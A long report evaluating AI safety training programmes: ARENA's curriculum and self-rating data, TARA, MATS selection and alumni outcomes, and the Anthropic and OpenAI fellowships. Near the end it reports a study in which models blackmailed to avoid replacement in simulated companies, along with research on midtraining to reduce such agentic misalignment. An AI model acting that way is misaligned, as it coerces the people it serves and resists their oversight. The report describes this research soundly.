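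Gabriel Wu's account suggests that the groups' main contribution is personal attention. Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, started with seven to ten students who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall. He credits older students with pushing him to apply for things and making sure he "didn't get lost along the way". This is hard to imitate in an online course, where a group of eight strangers may never speak again after the fifth call. These two stories are among those chosen to illustrate successes, as the article acknowledges.

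### ARENA week by week

A discussion course can teach why a model might be dangerous, but not how to analyse its inner workings. ARENA taught its eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations and fellowships share.

| Week | Subject | What participants work on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Neural networks | the PyTorch library, training methods, image networks, building GPT-2 |
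| 1 | Transformers and interpretability | finding out how a language model produces its answers |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | agents that learn from rewards, training models on human preferences |
| 3 | Evaluations | deciding what to test for, writing test questions, building and testing AI agents |
| 4 | Final project | a short piece of research, career talks, meetings with alumni |

A typical day starts with a lecture, followed by programming in pairs. Participants fill in a two-minute form every evening, and an algorithm uses their answers to match people who work well together. Anyone who gets stuck can ask for a teaching assistant through Slack. Around ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, but a similar number praised them.

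Interpretability was the most popular week, although some pairs got only halfway through the material. Only one person chose evaluations as a favourite. Participants found those exercises less polished, with less immediate feedback. Some wanted more help telling a good evaluation from a bad one, including how to judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful. This is difficult to teach because recognising that a test measures the wrong thing takes judgement, whereas a program can check whether a neural network runs.

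### Building a small transformer

By the end of the course, participants were most confident about building a toy transformer with one layer. Suppose such a model has to continue the text "salt and", and the only possible next words are "pepper" and "the". This example uses invented numbers and represents each word with two numbers, while the smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768.

1. **Turn the words into vectors.** "Salt" becomes (1, 0) and "and" becomes (0, 1). A real model also adds information about each word's position.
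2. **Score the earlier words.** The program multiplies each vector by tables of learned weights to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Say the query for "and" is (2, 0), the key for "salt" is (1, 0) and the key for "and" is (0, 1). Multiplying the query by each key, term by term, and adding up gives scores of 2 for "salt" and 0 for "and".
3. **Turn the scores into shares.** The program divides each score by the square root of 2, because the vectors have two entries. That leaves 1.41 and 0. It raises e (2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 4.11 and 1, and divides both by their total. "Salt" gets a share of 0.80 and "and" gets 0.20.
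4. **Mix the values.** If the values are (1, 0) for "salt" and (0, 1) for "and", the mixture is (0.80, 0.20). The program adds this to the original vector for "and", which becomes (0.80, 1.20).
5. **Predict the next word.** Each possible next word has a vector too, say (3, 1) for "pepper" and (0, 2) for "the". Multiplying as before gives scores of 3.6 and 2.4. The method from step 3, without the division by the square root, turns them into probabilities of 77% and 23%.

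Steps 2 to 4 are the attention mechanism. Without them, the model would predict from the vector for "and" alone and give "pepper" a probability of 27%. If "pepper" is the right answer, attention lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.26, calculated with the same formula as in logistic regression.

During training, the program has to hide every later word, or the model can copy the answer instead of predicting it. If a student forgets this, the loss will fall very quickly but the model will write nonsense. A full transformer also passes each vector through a small ordinary network after the attention step, and repeats these two steps in many layers. One participant felt that the day on GPT-2 had taught "months of work in just a few hours".

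Once participants can build a transformer, they can investigate one someone else has trained. They might look for an induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If "Okafor" followed "Ms" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". To find one, a student can give the model a random sequence of words followed by the same sequence again. The student then checks which heads, at each word in the repeat, put a large share of their attention on the word that came next the first time.

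### What ARENA added between January and May

The previous cohort finished on 6 February 2026, less than four months before the next one started. ARENA lists these additions for May:

- a chapter on alignment science, by ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall
- three interpretability methods: linear probes, like the one Wiryadi tested; activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity; and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an answer
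- reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, as in Stanford's maths assignment
- AI control, which is about limiting the harm from a model that people may not be able to trust

At least one of these was not entirely new, since ARENA had already listed linear probes among its January topics. Still, few universities could add this much in one spring. ARENA also keeps a stable core. Both cohorts studied the same subjects in the same order over five weeks, and the first week could have come from an ordinary machine-learning course.

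Working with AI coding agents was among the participants' most frequent requests for future courses. ARENA has people write networks by hand in pairs, which helps them understand the details, but many will go on to jobs where an agent writes most of the code. New material would also need time in the schedule, and some of the alignment science exercises already take longer than the day set aside for them.

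### Self-rated skill as evidence

ARENA asks participants to rate themselves out of 10 before and after the course. The last column shows how long the May participants thought they would have needed to learn the same material alone.

| Subject | January cohort | May cohort | Time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
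| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The gains are large and similar in both cohorts, so participants almost certainly learned something. But self-ratings measure how skilled people feel, and participants may judge themselves by a different standard after five weeks among experts. ARENA tried to check this by asking the May cohort how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought those ratings were about right, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which means their real improvement was smaller than it looks.

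The May cohort had low starting scores even though it was ARENA's most academically senior, with 12 people who had or were working towards a PhD, and came from the largest pool of applicants. ARENA suggests that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. That is believable, but if so, the ratings depend on people's modesty as well as their skill, and comparisons between cohorts mean little.

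Participants also rated themselves higher on particular exercises than on whole subjects. They gave themselves 6.0 for reinforcement learning in general, but 7.9 for building one kind of agent, which they had just done with help available. On building a one-layer transformer, 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks. ARENA could check this by asking participants to build one unaided on the last day, since it already has experience marking a coding test for applicants.

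The estimates in the last column add up to 9.6 weeks, the total time participants thought they would need to learn the material alone. ARENA taught it in four weeks, so by their estimates it saved them 5.6 weeks. Nearly all of the saving comes from the first three subjects, because participants thought they could have learned the week of material on evaluations in 1.3 weeks alone.

These estimates of weeks saved are guesses about what would have happened without the course. They assume that people would have finished the material anyway, so they mean little for someone who would have given up in the second week. One participant thought ARENA's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

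### Who got in, and who got jobs

ARENA 8.0 had 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous cohort. Applicants took a coding test, and ARENA interviewed some of them. The report's summary lists 30 offers, but a later section says ARENA selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't come. The second figure is probably right, because 27 people started the course. Of those, 26 finished.

ARENA looks for people who already program well and want to work on safety, and it says it is not an entry-level course. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Many people take a bootcamp to prepare for a research fellowship, but others do a fellowship first and then come to ARENA to fill gaps in their engineering.

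On the last day, the participants' job prospects were as follows:

| Situation | People |
|---|---|
| Confirmed full-time job in AI safety, starting within four months | 6 |
| In at least one hiring process | 6 |
| Applying | 8 |
| Planning to apply later | 5 |
| Not planning to work in AI safety | 1 |

ARENA calls these outcomes "an exceptional return", but all six people with confirmed jobs had their offers before the course began, so ARENA can't take credit for those jobs. Two of the six people in hiring processes entered them directly through being at ARENA or LISA, which is better evidence of the course's effect. ARENA counts these two as "counterfactual placements", although neither had been placed yet.

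Nobody could expect many job offers by the last afternoon, so this doesn't mean the course failed. It may also have helped the six do their new jobs better. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7, and 18 changed their career goals at least partly. To measure the course's effect on employment, ARENA would need to ask the other 20 again in six months or a year. It could also follow the applicants who narrowly failed the coding test, as Harvard and AI Singapore could with theirs.

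### For people who can't move to London

Many people with jobs or children cannot spend five weeks in London. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught much of ARENA's material in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025. Participants met from 9:30 to 5, worked in pairs and got help from a teaching assistant online. They typically studied for nearly three and a half more hours during the week. They spent the last three weeks on a project.

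TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants without a coding test or interviews, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150, and those who finished got A$165 back. The organisers left out reinforcement learning because ARENA's full course would have taken 25 Saturdays. Mixed skill levels caused some trouble, since fast and slow programmers don't always work well in pairs.

On average, the participants estimated that they had a 41.8% chance of finishing the ARENA material alone. This is another guess, but it supports the London participant who valued structure over speed. After the course, 15 of the 19 were more motivated to work in AI safety. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult. A Saturday course lets people find this out before they leave a job.

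TARA cost A$899 a person, or about £430. ARENA is far more expensive. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of £845,790 in January 2025, and if that paid for three cohorts of about 28, each place cost around £10,000. The comparison favours TARA because it had free rooms and volunteer organisers and used a curriculum that ARENA had already paid to write. TARA also lacked LISA's lunches, where ARENA's participants say they learned most about the field.

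By the time TARA reported its results, one participant had accepted an offer from a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety work through their projects. The organisers regret not giving participants more guidance on what to do next.

Other cities have copied the Saturday format. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* offers up to 12 places on 14 Saturdays from November 2026 to March 2027. Participants choose the parts of ARENA's material that suit their goals and can join at any point, so they don't have to wait for a course to begin. ARENA's May cohort began 11 weeks after its application deadline.

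## The MATS research fellowship

Research fellows work on open questions, unlike ARENA's participants, who spend most of their time on exercises with known solutions. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London that has taken in more than 600 people since late 2021. They include Jazon Szabo of the King's doctoral centre and, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research.

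### Twelve weeks and an extension

Fellows normally work on their research for 40 hours a week. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, or about 12 hours over the main programme. Mentors at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, commonly meet their fellows for two or three hours a week. Other mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

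Each fellow also has a research manager, a MATS employee who helps plan the project, restart it when it stalls and meet deadlines. Research managers see most fellows every week, so the mentor's hour can go to questions that need an expert.

The fellowship also includes seminars and workshops, but MATS advises people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments to think twice about applying. Fellows hand in a research plan partway through and present their work at the end.

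| Cohort | Main programme | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks from June | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks from 28 September | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks from 19 January | $19,200 | up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
| Summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August | $19,200 | $24,000 |

MATS also pays for housing, travel and weekday meals. Between the two summers, the stipend rises by 28% and the computing budget doubles.

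MATS held its first autumn cohort in 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. With that cohort, it added two tracks, or broad research areas, one for people who want to start organisations and one on biosecurity. The other five tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security.

About three quarters of fellows stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work so far. Across all fellows, the extension accounts for about 60% of the time spent at MATS, so the programme is much longer than the advertised 12 weeks. Someone who applied by the 6 September 2026 deadline and takes the longest extension will finish around the end of April 2028, having received about $111,000 in stipends.

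Many fellows told MATS that they produced their first presentable work in the extension. The extension also helps employers, several of whom told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently.

### New mentors instead of a syllabus

MATS has hardly any course material to revise, because fellows learn mainly from projects that come from their mentors. It selects mentors again for each cohort. According to MATS, 87 researchers applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the cohort had 80.

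Twelve advisers from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and funders rated these researchers out of 10, mostly rating those in the fields they knew best. Four advisers rated the typical applicant. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7, and some with averages between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research areas.

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Success rate |
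|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency (theories of how AI agents behave) | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Interpretability had the most applicants but the lowest success rate. MATS therefore shifted its training towards control and evaluations in a single round of applications, without retraining anyone. A university would probably have to hire new professors to do the same.

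Mentors can also choose projects very late. In summer 2026, a large group of mentors shared one pool of fellows. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, this group starts with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows try some projects for about a week, then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. A researcher can pitch an experiment on a model released the week before, so the revision delay almost disappears.

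Other mentors give fellows less choice. One stream, as MATS calls a group of fellows under one or more mentors, builds tests of how well AI can defend computer systems. Its mentors assign the direction of the project, and the fellows decide how to carry it out.

Because MATS has no syllabus, two fellows in the same cohort may learn almost nothing in common. MATS relies on short courses to teach the shared basics, and its ideal applicant already knows about as much as someone who has finished one of BlueDot's specialised courses.

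MATS can also teach only what established researchers want to work on, and a small group decides this. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows and fellows often choose projects. At first it kept the advisers' names private so they would be candid. After a reader objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain, MATS named ten of the twelve. They include Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, who have all been MATS mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But people outside this circle may still find it hard to get a new research area accepted.

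### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Until recently, mentors ran most of the selection. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, describes a form that listed 18 mentors in its first part. Ten had their own questions, some of which required answers of several hundred words. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them.

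The details come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an online analysis in 31 parts that names no author or publisher. It almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it, because it uses anonymised applications and mentors' private ratings and recommends changes for the next cohort. Notes about software bugs and "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work. The totals agree with MATS's published figures, which are a 4–7% selection rate and 120 fellows for that summer. The scoring formula is less certain because MATS's application pages don't mention it.

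The selection had three stages:

1. **Screening.** Applicants described their background and motivation and chose their tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. **Scoring.** A language model graded the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into one score.
3. **Mentors' review.** The remaining applicants chose streams. Mentors reviewed them, often with a test or an interview, and ranked the ones they wanted.

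*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one part of the analysis, gives the exact numbers.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

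Elsewhere, the analysis gives a figure of about 600 people who reached the mentors, probably counting only the empirical track, which 638 of the 804 had chosen.

Scoring removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage, so most applications were rejected on a language model's grades before a mentor considered them. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of their application unless a test or form allows it.

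### Scoring one applicant

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skill = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × maths

MATS first multiplied the research grade by a relevance factor of 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant.

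In an invented example, a programmer who has published a paper on how brain cells represent images applies to work on interpretability. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, the language model scores her 8 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 9 for software engineering, 5 for maths and 7 for soft skills. It classes her research as belonging to a neighbouring field.

- **Research:** 8 × 0.85 = 6.8
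- **Technical skill:** 0.50 × 6 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.7
- **Score:** 0.50 × 6.8 + 0.35 × 6.7 + 0.15 × 7 = 6.8

She would have scored 7.4 if the model had classified her paper as directly relevant and 5.8 if it had classified it as distant, so this one judgement can move her score by 1.6 points. Raising her machine-learning engineering rating from 6 to the maximum of 10 would add only 0.7.

*Are the composite weights right?* compares these weights, which were chosen by judgement, with the weights that would best have predicted which applicants mentors ranked. Under the new weights, research would count for 57%, maths for 23%, software engineering for 15%, soft skills for 5% and machine-learning engineering for nothing. The invented applicant would score 6.7 instead of 6.8. The new weights predicted mentors' choices slightly better, but the difference was small enough that it could be due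 to chance.

### Did the score pick the right people?

When one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't were picked at random from the empirical track, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. But the score itself partly caused this, because mentors never considered most of the low scorers. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

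The scoring stage also rejected some people whom a mentor wanted. Nanda runs his own selection and trains candidates before choosing among them. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the scoring stage, but eight of them ended up on a mentor's list, mostly his own. No mentor ranked any of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. Nanda had seen his trainees do research, which gave him better evidence than an application form.

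A ranking shows only whom mentors wanted, though, and how well fellows did once they arrived matters more. The analysis has no mentor ratings for summer 2026 yet, but *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers the three previous cohorts. Mentors rated fellows on knowledge of their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The author then used application data, such as education and a coding test, to predict the average rating.

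| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 7.7% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 33.9% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26.4% |

The text beneath these figures says that application data explain less than 25% of the variation, but two of the three figures contradict this. The text also mentions an earlier study of the summer 2025 cohort, and the author may have taken the 25% from there. A range of 8% to 34% is a better summary, but it is probably still too high. The summer 2025 calculation used at least seven measures for 67 people, and seven measures unrelated to the ratings would explain about 11% of the variation by chance.

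But mentors can rate only the people MATS admitted, who are all fairly strong. The same data might be much better for distinguishing them from the thousands MATS turned down. The ratings are also imprecise, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for all four qualities.

The coding test, from CodeSignal, did particularly badly. In three cohorts, applicants with high marks were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, marks had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The author recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still gave some empirical applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, possibly a different one. MATS also tests reasoning and research taste. In the summer 2026 research-taste test, applicants whom MATS flagged for cheating with AI scored well, but mentors rarely ranked them.

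Because these predictions are so weak, a rejection is little evidence of whether someone could do the research. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those asked. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so MATS reports a total of 78%.

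The survey can't show what the other 54% were doing, but simple arithmetic gives the limits:

share of all alumni = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × share of non-respondents

The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are often more willing to answer a survey about their careers. If non-respondents worked on alignment at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be 57%.

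The limits also depend on the definition, because an independent researcher may have a good grant or may be living on savings while looking for a job. They fall to 23% and 77% if the definition includes only people who were working or interning in the field.

A smaller follow-up shows that the first months after the fellowship can be uncertain. MATS contacted the 36 fellows from the extension that ended in July 2024, and 18 replied about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, including independent researchers, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety.

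According to MATS, mentors thought after the main programme that winter that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year. Five months after the extension, between one and three of the 18 worked at an established safety organisation, depending on which of MATS's two figures is right. The mentors may have judged the fellows' ability correctly but overestimated the number of jobs.

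### The 2025 survey and the 80% claim

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the anonymous analysis, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper limit.

The job figures are hard to use even as an upper limit. Of the 18 respondents from the most recent group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Some people could count in both categories, but a 94% overlap is implausible, and the text gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+". The answers about how MATS had helped are more believable. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

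MATS uses a different figure in its advertising. While recruiting for winter 2026, it said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, over 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. By August 2026, MATS had changed this to 75% of those who graduated before 2026. If the rate for the older group is still 80%, the rate for the 2025 graduates must be below 75%. They have had less time to find work, so a lower rate would not necessarily mean that the programme has got worse.

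These figures may be better than the survey figures. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% and 75% come from that search, they should have little non-response bias. But MATS doesn't give a method or define safety work alongside either figure. It is also unclear whether MATS counts people on extensions. A fellow from summer 2025 with a 12-month extension could still have been on a MATS stipend in August 2026. That fellow would belong in a separate category, like the apprentices AI Singapore hires itself.

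### What fellows would have done without MATS

Like AI Singapore's placement rate, these percentages come without a control group, so they can't show how many people would have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, the physicist who co-founded and runs MATS, accepts that it matters what participants would have done otherwise. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, he argued that many of those it rejected were very proficient and couldn't find anything better. He thinks participants should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor.

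MATS could make a comparison like that. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The two groups are probably similar, since at least one mentor wanted each person. MATS could look up both groups in 2028 and compare the share of each working on AI safety. The margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points with one cohort and about eight with three cohorts of that size. Some people on the waiting list will have done another fellowship, so the comparison would measure how much MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know.

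For now, the evidence is what alumni believe. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. In the same survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part, compared with 72% for mentorship. If they are right, some of the benefit comes from putting capable people in one building, which might not require so many scarce mentors.

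The best individual case is Hobbhahn's. He paused a PhD in machine learning to join MATS in early 2023 and came to think that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests for it. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the fellowship gave him time to develop the idea and find his first colleagues. He also credits personal grants and people who encouraged him to try. One organisation like Apollo may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, a difference that placement rates don't measure.

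A few alumni thought that MATS had harmed them. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another left feeling out of place in AI safety and lost interest, though they wondered whether this was useful to learn.

### Alumni who make AI more capable

Another objection is that MATS trains people who then help companies build more powerful models, which researchers call capabilities work. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was doing it. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because some of those people were outside the group it was studying. Three alumni from the period it was studying eventually chose this category. Two worked on training new models at Anthropic, one of them also on alignment, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

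People who left for capabilities work may have been less willing to answer a safety programme's survey, so their true share is probably higher. MATS's later career records show about one person in capabilities for every eight in safety.

MATS replied to the objection in 2023, arguing that most fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have worked in AI regardless. It also estimated that one more safety researcher is worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and much capabilities work achieves little. If the programme produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does more good than harm unless one capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. Nobody can measure either quantity, so people who are very worried about faster progress can reasonably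 reject the estimate.

MATS also said in its 2023 reply that it discouraged people who mainly wanted a career in AI by paying much less than a company internship. It had found that 30% of the alumni it surveyed would have come without a stipend. The argument about pay has also weakened since, because the stipend was $4,800 a month that summer and will be $6,400 in 2027, plus housing and meals. The higher pay lets people with rent or a family to support take part, but it also makes the fellowship more attractive to those with little interest in safety.

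The objection also depends on what counts as safety. Much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and many mentors work for companies that sell models. Several of these companies now run their own fellowships.

### Growing too fast

MATS expected 80 fellows in winter 2024–25 and 120 in summer 2026, and it now runs a third cohort each year. Three cohorts of 120 would add 360 new researchers a year to a field that McAleese estimated at about 1,100 people in 2025. Critics worry that there won't be enough jobs, and that people with a shallow grasp of the problem will lower the quality of the research.

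MATS replied to the concern about jobs in 2023 that some alumni start organisations that hire others, and that those who return to universities or industry can still do useful work or come back later. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo, is an example of the first. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up, according to MATS, though most founders won't create as many jobs as Hobbhahn has.

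On quality, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* disputes an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement. Kidd points out that the leading AI companies have since doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. This shows that an organisation can grow quickly and still produce powerful technology. But a company can judge new staff by whether its products work, and AI safety has no measure as clear.

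MATS also points to its acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But a lower rate can mean that more unsuitable people apply. One critic thought the typical fellow had become weaker, and that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival by the end of the programme. MATS staff called this incorrect and said mentors' ratings had consistently risen. A fellow who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought quality had slipped slightly, though the 2023 cohort had more very weak people.

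The ratings in *MATS fellow selection* support neither side. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, with no clear trend. Mentors probably judge fellows partly against what they have come to expect, so a steady average could hide a real change in the fellows. MATS staff agree that more mentors now care mainly about whether a fellow can run experiments well, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The staff consider this an improvement, but expect strategy to matter more again as AI takes over running experiments.

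## Fellowships inside AI companies and governments

Many MATS mentors work at AI companies and mentor for about an hour a week. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI started one in September 2026. In policy, the research organisation GovAI takes fellows for three months in London or Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people to work in American government offices and think tanks, usually for a year. Critics worry that the organisations training or paying these fellows have a stake in what they do afterwards.

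### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. According to Anthropic's advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, an American fellow costs about $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, not counting the mentor's time. The weekly pay is more than twice what MATS will offer in 2027, though MATS also covers housing.

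Applicants must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. They don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Selection involves references, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley office where many fellows work, handles the applications.

Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. The advert named 15 potential mentors, including Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Nicholas Carlini, who has also lectured on Harvard's safety course. The main research areas are:

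- supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check
- resisting attacks, and controlling models that may not be trustworthy
- "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw for researchers to study
- interpretability
- computer security
- the welfare of the models themselves

The advert, which closed in January 2026, said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Anthropic's call for the January 2027 cohort says that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% have joined the company to work full time on safety. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the programme got worse as it grew. The measures differ slightly, because some papers are never published and some people turn down offers, and the newest fellows have had little time to publish.

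The fellowship is partly a long job trial, since Anthropic asks for people who would be interested in working there. This is a sensible way to hire. MATS found that coding test marks had almost no relation to how well its fellows did, and an employer surely learns more from working with someone for four months. But we can't tell from the hiring rate how many fellows would have got a safety job anyway. Anthropic gives no figure for those who went to other organisations, saying only that it has supported "many more".

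### One project from question to result

AI companies write long documents, often called model specs or constitutions, about how a model should behave, then fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour. Two Anthropic fellows, Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, worked on a weakness in this method. Examples show a model what to do but not why, so it may learn a superficial pattern and fail in a new situation, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

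Fine-tuning examples that teach a model to prefer cream cheese to Brie de Meaux could be teaching it to favour American products or cheap ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which preference a model learns by adding a stage between its main training and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it.

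*Model Spec Midtraining Internalizes Principles Over Patterns*, an online summary, describes a test of two models that had identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Before the fine-tuning, one model trained on documents that linked the preferences to pro-American values, and the other trained on documents that linked them to affordability. After the fine-tuning, the first model took pro-American positions on unrelated subjects. Because the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

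The fellows also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. An earlier fellows' project had tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers used blackmail when facing replacement. According to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic proposes Model Spec Midtraining to improve alignment generalization* (2026), the extra stage and fine-tuning together sharply reduced such behaviour in two of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

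Li and Wichers published the work and its code on 5 May 2026, with three Anthropic researchers as co-authors. One of the three was also a lead author of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), which came out three days later and is about the same problem in Anthropic's own models. Minh Le, who also co-wrote that paper, had worked on subliminal learning as a fellow. In that project, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers developed the same preference, provided that both started from the same base model.

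The result may not carry over to every model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related method with another team's documents. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests. Because the documents were different, this isn't a failed replication of the fellows' work, but someone should test whether their result holds after the same later training.

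### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for outside researchers. The stipend and computing figures come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | four months | nearly five months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Computing | about $15,000 a month | about $15,000 a month |
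| Expected result | a public output, such as a paper | a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Company systems | fellows mostly use open models and public services | no internal access |
| Jobs afterwards | wants people interested in joining | not part of the announcement |

OpenAI also invites people from social science, privacy research and human-computer interaction, and its priorities include ethics and privacy as well as severe misuse. Some of its fellows share the Constellation office with fellows from other programmes. The fellowship has no results to judge yet. Applications closed on 3 May and the fellowship ends on 5 February 2027, so a project takes nine months from application to finish.

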